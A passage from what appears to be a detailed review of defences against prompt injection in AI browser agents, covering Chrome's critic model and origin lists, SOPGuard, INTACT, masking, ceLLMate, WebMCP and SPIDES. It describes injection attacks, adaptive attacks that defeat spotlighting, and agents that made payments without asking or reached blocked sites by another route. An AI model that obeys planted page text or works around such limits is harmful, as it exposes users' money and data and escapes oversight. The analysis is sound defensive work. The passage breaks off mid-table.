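According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, which ordinary code identifies from a fixed list. It also asks before it signs in with Google Password Manager. Before purchases, messages and other consequential steps, it "will try to pause" and either get permission or leave the step to the user.

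The word "try" matters because Chrome first has to recognise that a step is consequential. Parker says Google is still working on edge cases. The user can follow a log of the agent's steps and take over at any time, but Parker doesn't mention any task that requires the user to watch.

The products differ in when they ask, and the evidence for each has a different date:

| Product | When it hands a decision to the user | Known gap |
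|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 design | Listed sensitive sites, password sign-ins, purchases and messages | It has to recognise consequential steps |
| OpenAI's Operator and Atlas, 2025 | Purchases and emails, and in Operator also new accounts and location sharing | Operator submitted a disguised payment without asking |
| Claude in Chrome, 2026 | Depends on the user's setting, but includes opening financial sites, which Anthropic's earlier guidance described as blocked | One setting skips all approvals |
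| Perplexity's Comet, 2025 | Left the checkout to the user in some runs | Bought from a fake shop without asking in others |

The same model may consult the user in one product and not in another. Tang and colleagues found that Operator and Anthropic's own agent sometimes paused to consult the user, for example before accepting terms of service. The four agents they built on the Browser Use framework, one of which used an Anthropic model, never did so as a precaution and stopped only when they couldn't finish the task.

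Confirmations stop some attacks, and they often interrupted the simple injections that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried. Anthropic's extension shows a "HIGH RISK" warning when a user chooses to let Claude act without asking, but that warning can't include details of a particular payment Claude makes later.

### Prompts written by a misled agent

A confirmation is useful only if it describes what the agent is about to do. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay her plumber, and a web page misleads the agent into using a stranger's account number. If the agent's model also writes the confirmation, the same page can influence the wording. The user may see only "Pay the plumber $200?" and approve a payment to the stranger.

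*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness. Agents' confirmation prompts usually contain text from the model or labels from the page, and an attacker can influence both. A button's label may also have little to do with what the button does. Attackers can hide the important part of a request among harmless details, so the user misunderstands what she is approving.

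In their alternative, the browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit. It shows these details in its own interface, where the page can't alter them, and notes whether each came from the user's request or from a page. In the plumber example, the user would see the account number and learn that a web page had supplied it. The browser refuses the action unless she approves it and, just before carrying it out, checks that nothing has changed.

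Irshad and colleagues tested this in a working browser with five open-weight models and 24 scenarios. No attack succeeded with the new prompt. Without it, the success rate was at least 68% according to the paper's abstract, or at least 80% according to its introduction. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the new prompt, which didn't wrongly block any of them.

However, a simulated user answered the prompts, so the test shows that the browser can give people the right information, but not that they will read it. The prompt also would not help a user who mistakes a fake shop for a real one, because it would describe the payment accurately.

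Prompts can also be uninformative without any attack. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask the user to allow an action without identifying it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines workflows in which each step looks harmless but the steps together do something the user would refuse. It proposes showing the current request together with the earlier actions and their combined effect.

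### Whether people read what they approve

Concern about repeated prompts predates AI agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that frequent prompts tire people and lead to less secure behaviour, citing 2010 work by Motiee and colleagues on the prompts Windows shows before a program gets extra privileges. The older studies of phishing warnings suggest the same.

Yan (2026) tested the problem directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

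Yan compared three designs. Some participants approved or refused every action. For others, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent on decisions |
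|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who had to approve or reject every action still approved 40% of the ones they hadn't requested. Most allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved about a third of the unrequested actions. 12 of 34 people let the agent read private messages. The prompts described each action plainly, so misleading wording can't explain these approvals.

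The results also don't fit a simple account of fatigue, because the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most. Those who set rules chose "ask" 81% of the time and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, but the study can't show this. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. Participants weren't risking real money, and the sessions of about 11 minutes were too short for habits to form.

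*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides longer-term evidence from programming. As people gained experience reviewing AI-written code, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they asked for changes half as often. This suggests that they scrutinized the code less, although their reviews took longer and the code may have improved.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they have come to trust it. This is a problem for any product that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future. Agents may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing.

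Some users let agents act without asking for consent at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts. With prompts on, a user could face hundreds of them in one session.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews about everyday AI use that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an improved interface helped people find errors faster, but it raised their confidence most when they had accepted a bad answer.

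### Few prompts or many

The supervision study by Tang and colleagues gives some reason to prefer few prompts. People watching Operator mostly accepted what it did, but they almost always examined its explicit requests, such as those before placing an order. They supervised only eight tasks each, so they may have paid more attention than they would after months of use.

Frequent prompts also take time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they had to make all 18. At that rate, an agent that asked 100 times a day would take up about 13 minutes of the user's day, and many users would probably turn the prompts off.

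A designer whose agent asks for consent only at consequential steps has to decide which steps those are. Payments and deletions are easy to identify. A reply on a public site looks routine, even if it contains something the agent read in the user's email. Asking before every message would catch more leaks, but users whose agents handle their correspondence would have to approve messages throughout the day.

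It helps if code decides which steps need the user's consent, because text on a page can't make code treat a payment as routine. In Iqbal's design, the agent's software asks the user before acting on anything a third party put on the page, whatever the model has concluded. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no product that adjusted its prompts to the risk of each action. Claude in Chrome's newer automatic check comes closer, but users who rely on it have to trust it to flag the actions that matter.

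An imperfect prompt can still be a useful second barrier. Suppose an attack misleads the agent once in 100 attempts, and the user refuses 60% of the resulting requests, roughly the best rate in Yan's study. The attack then succeeds once in 250 attempts. This assumes that the user sees what the agent is really about to do. If the attacker can also influence the prompt, the user may refuse far fewer requests.

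It therefore seems better to ask for consent rarely, before steps that the user can't undo, and to take the details shown in the prompt from the action itself. A reviewer can count the prompts during an hour of ordinary work, then have the agent submit a dummy payment form and compare the confirmation prompt with the data the form sends.

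## Redesigns that change only the browser or the agent

A browser maker can add some protections without waiting for websites to change. It can train the agent's model to ignore injected instructions, put a check between the model and the browser, or change what the model receives from each page. It makes sense to start with training, because the other defences don't have to catch instructions the model ignores.

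### Training models to resist injection

Developers collect known injections and train the model to carry on with the user's task when it meets one. The results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the report that a lab publishes about a new model) gives a success rate of 0% for attacks on browser agents across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives more detail about other kinds of agent:

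| Test | Model | Detectors for injected text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on coding, tool-using and screen-operating agents | Fable 5.1 | Off | 0.1% on the first attempt, 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Refined attacks on coding agents | Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Refined attacks on coding agents | Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% of attempts, in 18 of 40 scenarios |
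| Refined attacks on coding agents | Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% of attempts, in 5 of 40 scenarios |

The known attacks came from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. For most other developers' models, an attacker had a 24% to 53% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. For the refined attacks, Gray Swan trained an attacking program against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and that they risk being detected if they keep trying. Sonnet 5 did much better than the more capable Fable 5.1, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the safest choice for an agent.

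These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, so a reviewer should look up the rates for whichever model the product uses.

### What a low rate assures

A low attack success rate is good evidence that attacks resembling those in the test will rarely work, but weaker evidence about new attacks. In July, Opus 5 had a 2.0% rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, and Fable 5 had 2.8%. By September, the rates had risen to 4.8% and 6.5%, after Anthropic added nine of Gray Swan's scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic had also started routing some requests to an older model during the test, but the new attacks probably explain most of the increase.

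Anthropic's browser extension has a similar history. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a 1% attack success rate against an attacker who combined known techniques, and called this a meaningful risk. But the November 2025 safeguards let through 16.7% of professional testers' attacks in the later test described above. The two tests may count successes differently, but a reviewer who relied on the first figure would have been too optimistic.

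The 0% for Opus 5 also doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The sample wasn't random, however. For the browser tests in the September card, Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

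The best evidence for that warning is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence adaptively, trying an attack, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attempt. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, including some that involved training the model on earlier attacks.

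One of the 12 defenses was spotlighting, which marks off the text that the model should trust. Standard attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A competition with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

Nasr and colleagues showed that a failure rate near zero means little until someone has tried hard to break that particular defence. Their results don't mean that current agents fail 90% of the time. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, so they gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. They didn't measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They also tested each defence separately, whereas products combine several.

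Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts they cover. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If Fable 5.1's 2.05% rate had applied equally to every attempt in the coding test, an attacker with 200 attempts would have succeeded in about 98% of scenarios, but the actual share was 45%. Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to attack than average.

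An attacker can also reach many people with the same text. If 10,000 agents read a comment that has a 0.1% chance of misleading each of them, about ten will follow it. If the comment works well on a popular model, it may mislead nearly every agent that uses the model for the same task. For these reasons, a browser also needs to limit what a misled agent can do.

### How Chrome checks its agent

According to Parker, Gemini plans the Chrome agent's actions after reading web pages. Google uses spotlighting and trains Gemini on known attacks, but Parker still regards Gemini as inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Chrome therefore adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action before the browser carries it out.

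Suppose the user asks the agent to put a recipe's ingredients in her online shopping basket, and text on the recipe page misleads the planner into proposing to open her webmail. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but not the page. It checks only whether the action serves the user's request. Opening her webmail doesn't, so the critic rejects the action and sends the planner the reason. After repeated rejections, the planner can return the task to the user.

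The critic is harder to mislead because text from the attacker's page doesn't reach it directly, but it also has less information. In the earlier example of a payment to a plumber, the wrong account number came from a page, but to the critic the proposed payment would still look like exactly what the user wanted. Parker doesn't specify how much of the text the agent is about to type reaches the critic. If the critic receives the full text, an attacker might influence it through the planner, but without that text it can't detect private information in an otherwise ordinary message.

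Chrome's other main limit is two lists of origins that it keeps for each session. The agent may only read content from origins on the read-only list, but may read, click and type on those on the read-writable list. In the recipe example, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. The webmail would be on neither list, so a misled agent couldn't search it for a login code.

Before the agent opens a new origin, Chrome uses a version of the critic to check whether the site is relevant. It applies the same check when a page tries to send the agent somewhere new. Chrome also uses ordinary code to check web addresses that the model writes, and allows only known, public ones, because an address can carry private data to whoever owns the site.

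Another model checks every page for injected instructions, and the browser asks for the user's consent before purchases and other sensitive steps. Google also runs automated attacks on the system and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches. But Parker's account gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each defense helps.

### How Chrome decides what is relevant

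How well the lists work depends on which origins are on them, and how to choose those origins is still an open problem. Suppose the user asks her agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon. An airline and a hotel are clearly relevant. Her webmail might be too, because it contains an old booking she wants to change, and a travel forum might have useful advice. If Chrome admits all four and lets the agent write on the forum, a stranger's post there could get the agent to publish something from her email. If Chrome leaves out the webmail, the agent may get stuck or have to ask her.

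The model that makes this decision doesn't receive web content, but the planner that proposes the origins has read the pages. Parker says Google will tune the system to reduce unnecessary friction while improving security, but gives no rule for cases like the webmail. The first version tracked only the read-writable list, so an agent couldn't act on unlisted sites, but the design's separate limit on reading wasn't yet in place.

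Even correct lists allow some leaks. If a task needs both the webmail and the forum, the lists let data pass between them. To decide whether to allow a particular transfer, the browser would have to track where the data came from.

### How SOPGuard tracks data

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, keeps a record of where text came from. It works in four steps:

1. **Label.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text together with the page's origin.
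2. **Carry the labels forward.** When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which stored items it used. The new text gets all their labels.
3. **Compare.** When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. **Ask.** If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user the origins involved, with buttons to approve or deny the transfer.

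Suppose a user wants a quote from an electricity comparison site. Her agent reads three bills on her supplier's site, opens the comparison site, and works out her average bill:

| Item | Content | Labels | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bills of $80, $90 and $115 | power.example | – |
| 2 | Text of the comparison page | compare.example | – |
| 3 | Average bill of $95 | power.example | Item 1 |

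The number 95 doesn't appear on any bill, so a search for copied text would miss it. SOPGuard labels it as coming from item 1. When the agent tries to enter it at compare.example, the labels don't match and the user has to approve the entry. If the agent instead copies the name of a tariff from item 2 into the same form, the labels match and it can continue without asking.

A new item gets all the labels of the items used to make it. SOPGuard asks the user for approval whenever a text's labels include an origin other than that of the destination page. A sentence that combined the average bill with the tariff would have both labels, so it would also need approval.

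The second step is the hard part. A browser could label everything the agent writes with every origin the agent has visited, which would avoid relying on the model, but then even the tariff's name would carry the supplier's label and the user would get a pointless prompt. Wang and colleagues instead had the model choose the labels, and compared its choices with labels assigned by people. They divided the number of labels in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect answer scored 1. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight.

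The dangerous labeling mistake is to give private data only the destination's own label, because SOPGuard then doesn't prompt the user. If text from two other sites gets only one of their labels, that label still differs from the destination's, so SOPGuard still prompts the user.

### What zero violations means

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero on SOPBench, a benchmark from the same creators, both with and without an attacker. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, depending on the model and the test, and did not change the number of tasks the agent completed by a statistically detectable amount. It also makes extra model calls, which cost money.

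Zero here means that no transfer the benchmark counts as a violation went ahead without the user's approval. Wang and colleagues don't count transfers that the user approves when prompted, because she has authorised them. This definition is reasonable, but people approve many things they never asked for, so SOPGuard would protect real users less well than the figure suggests.

An attacker can also try to corrupt the labels. The model that assigns them has read the attacker's page, which might mislead it into labelling private data as coming from that page. Wang and colleagues tried this in 100 cases. Handwritten text hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically refined text raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. One reason the attacks had so little effect is that SOPGuard first searches its records for the data it has to label, and doesn't need the model if it finds a match.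 The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and judging by the history of other defences, someone will probably look for them.

SOPGuard has a narrower purpose than Chrome's design. It doesn't stop a misled agent from deleting the user's email or making a payment with details from the same site, because neither action moves data between origins. Wang and colleagues describe the check only for actions that type text into a page, so an agent that put private data in a web address might avoid it. Chrome's address check is meant to prevent this.

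### Who wrote each part of a page

Chrome and SOPGuard use origins to decide whose content the agent is reading. Iqbal shows that within a page, origins often don't show whose content it is. If a shop loads an advertising company's script and the script adds a "Buy now" button, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. Chrome's frame restrictions don't hide the button, because it isn't in a separate frame. SOPGuard would presumably give it the shop's label.

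To measure the problem, Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on the landing pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. The browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the host site, and 90.3% of third-party elements that accept text. On 86% of the pages, it attributed at least one third-party element to the host site.

These figures include some elements that the site created and an outside script only changed. Iqbal also identifies parties by domain name, so a company's own images or scripts count as third-party content if they are kept on a second domain. The share written by actual outsiders is therefore somewhat lower. Still, an agent that trusts everything from the host site's origin is trusting many people the site's owner may never have heard of.

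### How INTACT limits each element

INTACT, which Iqbal introduced in October 2026, uses this record of authorship to control an agent. It runs on an ordinary copy of Chromium and needs no changes to websites:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records who created or changed each element.
2. It works out what each element can do under the web's existing rules. For example, a link can open a page, a text box accepts typing, and a plain paragraph does neither.
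3. It picks the part of the page that the task needs and shows the model one element at a time. The model also gets the user's request and a short log of the steps so far, which contains no text from the page.
4. Ordinary code carries out the model's choice only if the element allows it. If a third party created or changed the element, the code asks the user first.

When the model searches a shop for paper towels, it first receives the search box and chooses to type the query. When it later receives the search button, it sees from the log that it has just typed into a box in the same form, so it chooses to click. It doesn't need to read the rest of the page.

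The same restriction limits the effect of an attack. In one of Iqbal's demonstrations, a user wants to open insurer A's quote on a comparison page, where a stranger has added a note telling AI assistants to open insurer B's instead. A conventional planner, which receives the whole page at once, opened B's quote. INTACT's model also read the note, but while reading it could act only on the note, which has nothing to click. When the model reached the links, it was no longer shown the note, and it opened A's quote.

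Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real pages with one attack added to each. Iqbal instructed the model to follow any injected instruction, so the test measured how much damage a fully misled model could do. With the conventional planner, 73.1% of attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each of those could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

Nearly all of those (132 of 140) used an element that the attacker had added, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. INTACT can't prevent this by isolating elements, because the instruction and the button are the same element. Even then, the model never copied the page's data into the attacker's text box, because it hadn't received the data. The conventional planner copied the data in 63.2% of the attacks meant to make it do so.

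The consent requests probably won't be too frequent. Without an attack, INTACT would have interrupted the user in 112 of the 1,091 tasks, and in about half of those, the reason was to answer a cookie notice from an outside company.

### What INTACT costs

Some tasks require the agent to consider several elements together. For example, INTACT's planner can't compare the prices of two laptops, because it never receives both. Iqbal used a language model to judge plans made with and without this isolation. By the model's judgment, isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, meaning that only the plan made without isolation offered what the user needed.

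The real figure is probably higher. The judge model gave no clear verdict on roughly a third of the plans, often because the outcome depended on a later page. It reached a verdict on both plans for 611 tasks, and the 40 disrupted tasks are 6.5% of those. Nobody carried out the plans, and the same model wrote and judged them. INTACT's plans also lacked 30% of the steps in the conventional plans, although many of the missing steps only dismissed cookie notices or were in a part of the page that INTACT hadn't selected.

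INTACT is also slow. It took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task on one page, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. At 83 seconds per page, planning a ten-page task would take almost 14 minutes. INTACT also cost 2.1 times as much, though the difference is only about a quarter of a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would reduce the median planning time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built this version.

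### How the three designs compare

| | Chrome | SOPGuard | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it trusts | A second model's judgement of what fits the task | The agent's model to trace its sources, and the user to answer prompts | The host site's own content, its record of who wrote what, and the user |
| What it misses | Misuse of sites that the task needs | Harm within one site, and third-party content with the host's origin | Attacks across several pages, and hostile content that the host site delivers |
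| What it costs | Some blocked or interrupted tasks, with no published rate | 2.07% to 5.79% more running time, extra model calls, and prompts for legitimate transfers | Much slower planning, about twice the model cost, and some lost functions |
| Published result | None | No violations on its own benchmark | 12.8% of attacks got through, against 73.1% |

The results in the last row can't be used to rank the three designs, because no one has run them against the same attacks. SOPGuard's test counted data moving between sites, while INTACT's counted planned steps on a single page, using a model that always obeyed the attacker.

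These designs would also act at different points. In Brave's demonstration, a Reddit comment made Comet fetch a login code from the user's webmail and post it. Chrome's design should stop the agent from opening the webmail, because the user had only asked for a summary of a Reddit post. SOPGuard would let the agent read the code but ask the user before the agent posted it on Reddit. With INTACT, the comment would contain nothing for the agent to click and couldn't direct it to anything else on the page. But INTACT's tests didn't include summaries, because every task had to end in an action.

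A browser could combine these designs. INTACT's record of authorship might give SOPGuard more accurate labels, and Chrome's lists could cover the movement between pages that INTACT leaves out. But each design has its own consent prompts, and a user who saw all of them might soon stop reading them.

The combination would still have trouble with comments and reviews. INTACT trusts whatever the host site's server and scripts deliver, which on a site like Reddit can include every user's comments. If a stranger's comment contained a link, INTACT would treat the link as Reddit's own and could let a misled agent open it without asking. The browser generally has no reliable way to identify text written by users unless the site marks it.

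## Redesigns that need websites to cooperate

A browser can't reliably tell a shop's own description from a customer's review, but the shop's developers can, since they built the part of the page that displays reviews. Some designers therefore want websites to give agents this information.

Private data raises the same problem, because a shop's public reviews and a customer's order history have the same origin. Zverev and colleagues argue that a defence based only on origin works badly either way. If it trusts the whole page, a review can lead the agent to buy something. If it distrusts the whole page, the user has to approve every important step.

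Four designs ask websites for different kinds of help:

- **Untrusted Content Masking:** the site marks text that it can't vouch for.
- **ceLLMate:** the site publishes what each kind of request to its server does.
- **WebMCP:** the site offers agents a set of defined functions.
- **SPIDES:** the site marks both untrusted text and private data.

### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, propose that site owners mark reviews, comments, advertisements and any other content from outsiders. Software then replaces each marked part with a labelled placeholder before the agent's main model receives the page. The model can still use the menus, the buttons and the owner's own text.

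If a task depends on a review, the main model sends a question about it to a second model, which can read the review but can't take actions. The second model must answer with yes or no, a number, a date or one choice from a short list. An instruction in the review can make this answer wrong, but the main model never reads the instruction itself.

The researchers tested masking on ten websites of their own and on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. On the ten sites, three models completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. On GitLab, four kinds of task failed because they needed free text, such as the names of a project's main contributors. The agents could complete these once the user could approve a text answer.

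In a separate security test on GitLab, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 when masking was used. The success rate was 17% with no defence and 8% with a warning in the model's instructions. These rates are low partly because Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks even without a defence. Masking should work even with a model that resists none of them, which is a better argument for it than these results.

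But masking doesn't stop false information. In the earlier example of paying a plumber, a stranger's account number would still be valid. Nikolić and colleagues describe a similar failure on GitLab, where the agent finds the user's project by asking the second model whether each hidden name is the right one. A false "yes" could make the agent carry out the user's request in an attacker's project. They suggest asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

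An attacker has less influence over a task that combines many reviews. The second model reads each review separately, so a hostile review can change only the answer the model gives for that review.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits what an agent can do but not what it can read. Rules about clicks don't work well, because a click on the same spot might open an email on one page and delete it on another. When the researchers blocked an agent from going directly to a website, it reached the site through a search engine. But changing anything in the user's account normally requires a request to the site's server, and that request has a definite meaning.

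In ceLLMate, each site publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists the requests that matter for security and explains what each one does. The site's developers or another trusted party then write policies that, for example, let an agent view the basket or place an order below a certain price.

Suppose the user asks her agent to check out her Amazon basket if the total is under $50:

1. A model reads her request, but no web pages, and selects the site and the policies that the task needs.
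2. She confirms the selection, including the $50 limit.
3. A browser extension checks each request that the agent causes, and blocks those the policies don't allow.

A misled agent could get around the limit by placing two orders for $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one order.

Meng and colleagues tested the first step with three models, which chose the right policies in at least 94% of tasks in each category. The models were less reliable when they also had to fill in details such as price limits, and got both the policies and the details right in 81% to 97% of the relevant shopping tasks. These errors are one reason to have the user confirm the result.

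To test ceLLMate's blocking, the researchers wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab functions and ran scripts that carried out 12 attacks directly, as if the agent had obeyed the attacker completely. ceLLMate blocked all 12. In a separate test, it increased the time needed to move through a series of pages by 7.25% to 15%.

Each attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the result shows that the blocking works but not that the policies cover every kind of harm. If the task requires posting a comment, a misled agent can still put private information in it, because ceLLMate checks whether the agent may comment but not what the comment contains or where the text came from.

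### Functions made for agents

WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) lets a site offer functions that an agent can call directly. An airline's page might offer one that takes two cities and a date and returns flights, so the agent doesn't have to find the right boxes and buttons. Developers write these functions in JavaScript or add descriptions to an ordinary web form (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

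Google and Microsoft lead the work on *WebMCP* (Web Machine Learning Community Group), which is still a draft specification and not a W3C standard. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were already putting it into live products. A public trial in Chrome runs from version 149 through version 156, and ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP, according to *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026).

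WebMCP's main purpose is to make agents faster and more reliable, but it also lets a site attach security hints to a function. The Chrome for Developers guidance for websites recommends three. The first marks a function as one that may return content from outsiders, the second as one that does something important, such as transferring money, and the third as one that changes nothing. An agent can use these hints to decide when to be careful or ask the user.

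Chrome's guidance for agent builders describes two ways these functions can mislead an agent. A malicious site can hide instructions in a function's name or description, and an honest site's function can return a stranger's comment that contains instructions. The guidance recommends limiting which sites the agent can contact and assuming that a function changes something unless the site clearly states otherwise.

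Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June (Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). It wants sites to improve their ordinary markup and accessibility information, which would also help people. Its statement quotes the specification's caveat that there is "no guarantee" that a function does what it declares (reproduced in hidde.blog, *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

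W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for the web, was divided over WebMCP. In an August meeting recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Dominic Farolino of Google, a main contact for the proposal, argued that agents already mix up data from different sites without WebMCP, and that the solution belongs in the agent or the browser. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, replied that building WebMCP into the web before solving these problems would make them worse. The group had not agreed on a position by 21 September. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the privacy reviewers had not responded officially by 20 August.

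Farolino seems right that WebMCP can't solve these problems by itself, so a reviewer shouldn't give a product credit for security just because it supports WebMCP. It matters more whether the product's code acts on the hints, for example by requiring the user's consent before a payment, or only passes them to the model.

### How SPIDES labels and hides content

SPIDES, published in October 2026 by a team mostly from Microsoft, uses information-flow control, which labels data by its source and permitted readers and blocks actions that would violate those labels. SOPGuard also tracks where data came from, but only by origin, whereas SPIDES has the site's operator label individual parts of a page.

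The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts to do this, and SPIDES assumes that she has accounts only on those sites. Each part of a page has two labels:

- **Trust.** The content is trusted if the operator can vouch for it, and untrusted if it comes from someone else, such as a reviewer.
- **Readers.** The content may be public, or the operator may restrict it to the user and particular origins.

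A part without its own label takes the label of whatever encloses it. If nothing enclosing it has a label, SPIDES treats the part as trusted and public. On sites that aren't on the user's list, SPIDES ignores the operator's labels and treats everything as untrusted and public.

SPIDES also labels the agent's context, which is everything the main model has received so far. The context starts as trusted and public. Let I<sub>c</sub> and R<sub>c</sub> be its trust label and permitted readers, and let I and R be those of some content on a page. SPIDES hides the content if

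(I<sub>c</sub> = trusted and I = untrusted) or R<sub>c</sub> ⊄ R.

The first condition keeps untrusted text away from a model that hasn't yet read any. The second hides private content from the model if someone who may receive the context isn't allowed to see that content. In both cases, the model gets a numbered placeholder instead.

The agent can put a placeholder's content into a form without reading it. It can also have an isolated second model work on the content, and the result stays hidden too. If the main model needs to read the content, it can reveal the placeholder, which changes the context's labels. Untrusted content makes the whole context untrusted, and private content reduces the permitted readers to R<sub>c</sub> ∩ R. The labels never become looser during the task, because the model may already have acted on what it read.

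### What SPIDES checks before an action

Before the agent acts, ordinary code checks up to two conditions. The *trusted-action* condition holds if neither the context nor what the agent is about to send contains anything untrusted. The *permitted-flow* condition holds if the receiving origin is allowed to read both.

| What the agent wants to do | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Read a page | Nothing |
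| Fill in a form without submitting it | Either condition |
| Open a page, click or submit on an unlisted site | Either condition |
| Open a page, click or submit on a listed site | The trusted-action condition |
| Run its own code in a page | SPIDES always blocks this |

If the agent doesn't meet the requirement, SPIDES asks the user. The rule is strictest on listed sites because the agent may be signed in there. The browser can't reliably predict whether a click will open a harmless link or delete an account.

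### A shop page with a review and a saved card

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page for £79 earbuds. The shop marks the product's name and price as trusted, and a customer's review, which contains an instruction meant for agents, as untrusted. It restricts the user's saved card details to the user and the shop.

An ordinary agent would read the whole page, but with SPIDES, the main model first receives the name and price, and placeholders for the review and the card. If the model then reveals the card, the review stays hidden and the context stays trusted, but only the user and the shop are now permitted readers.

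The rules then give these results:

| What the model has revealed | Click "Buy" in the shop | Enter the card in the shop's form | Enter the card in another site's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the card | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The review, with or without the card | Ask the user | Allowed | Ask the user |

SPIDES lets the agent enter the card on another site without asking the user when nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, because the decision then can't have come from an attacker. The user may well have asked for it. But the agent could also have made a mistake, and SPIDES would not ask the user in that case either.

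### Testing SPIDES on 28 linked websites

SPIDES was compared with other defences on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites built for the test, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Sixteen of the sites were on the user's trusted list and were labelled by hand. The test had 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The attacks came from hostile websites, posts on trusted sites and framed pages such as advertisements.

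The researchers assumed that an attacker controls a model's output whenever the model has read untrusted content. For the 50 attacks that used instructions, once the instruction reached the main model, they replaced that model's choice with the attacker's actions. For the other six, which used false data, they let the models respond normally, so those tests were less severe.

They ran everything five times with each of five models:

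| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
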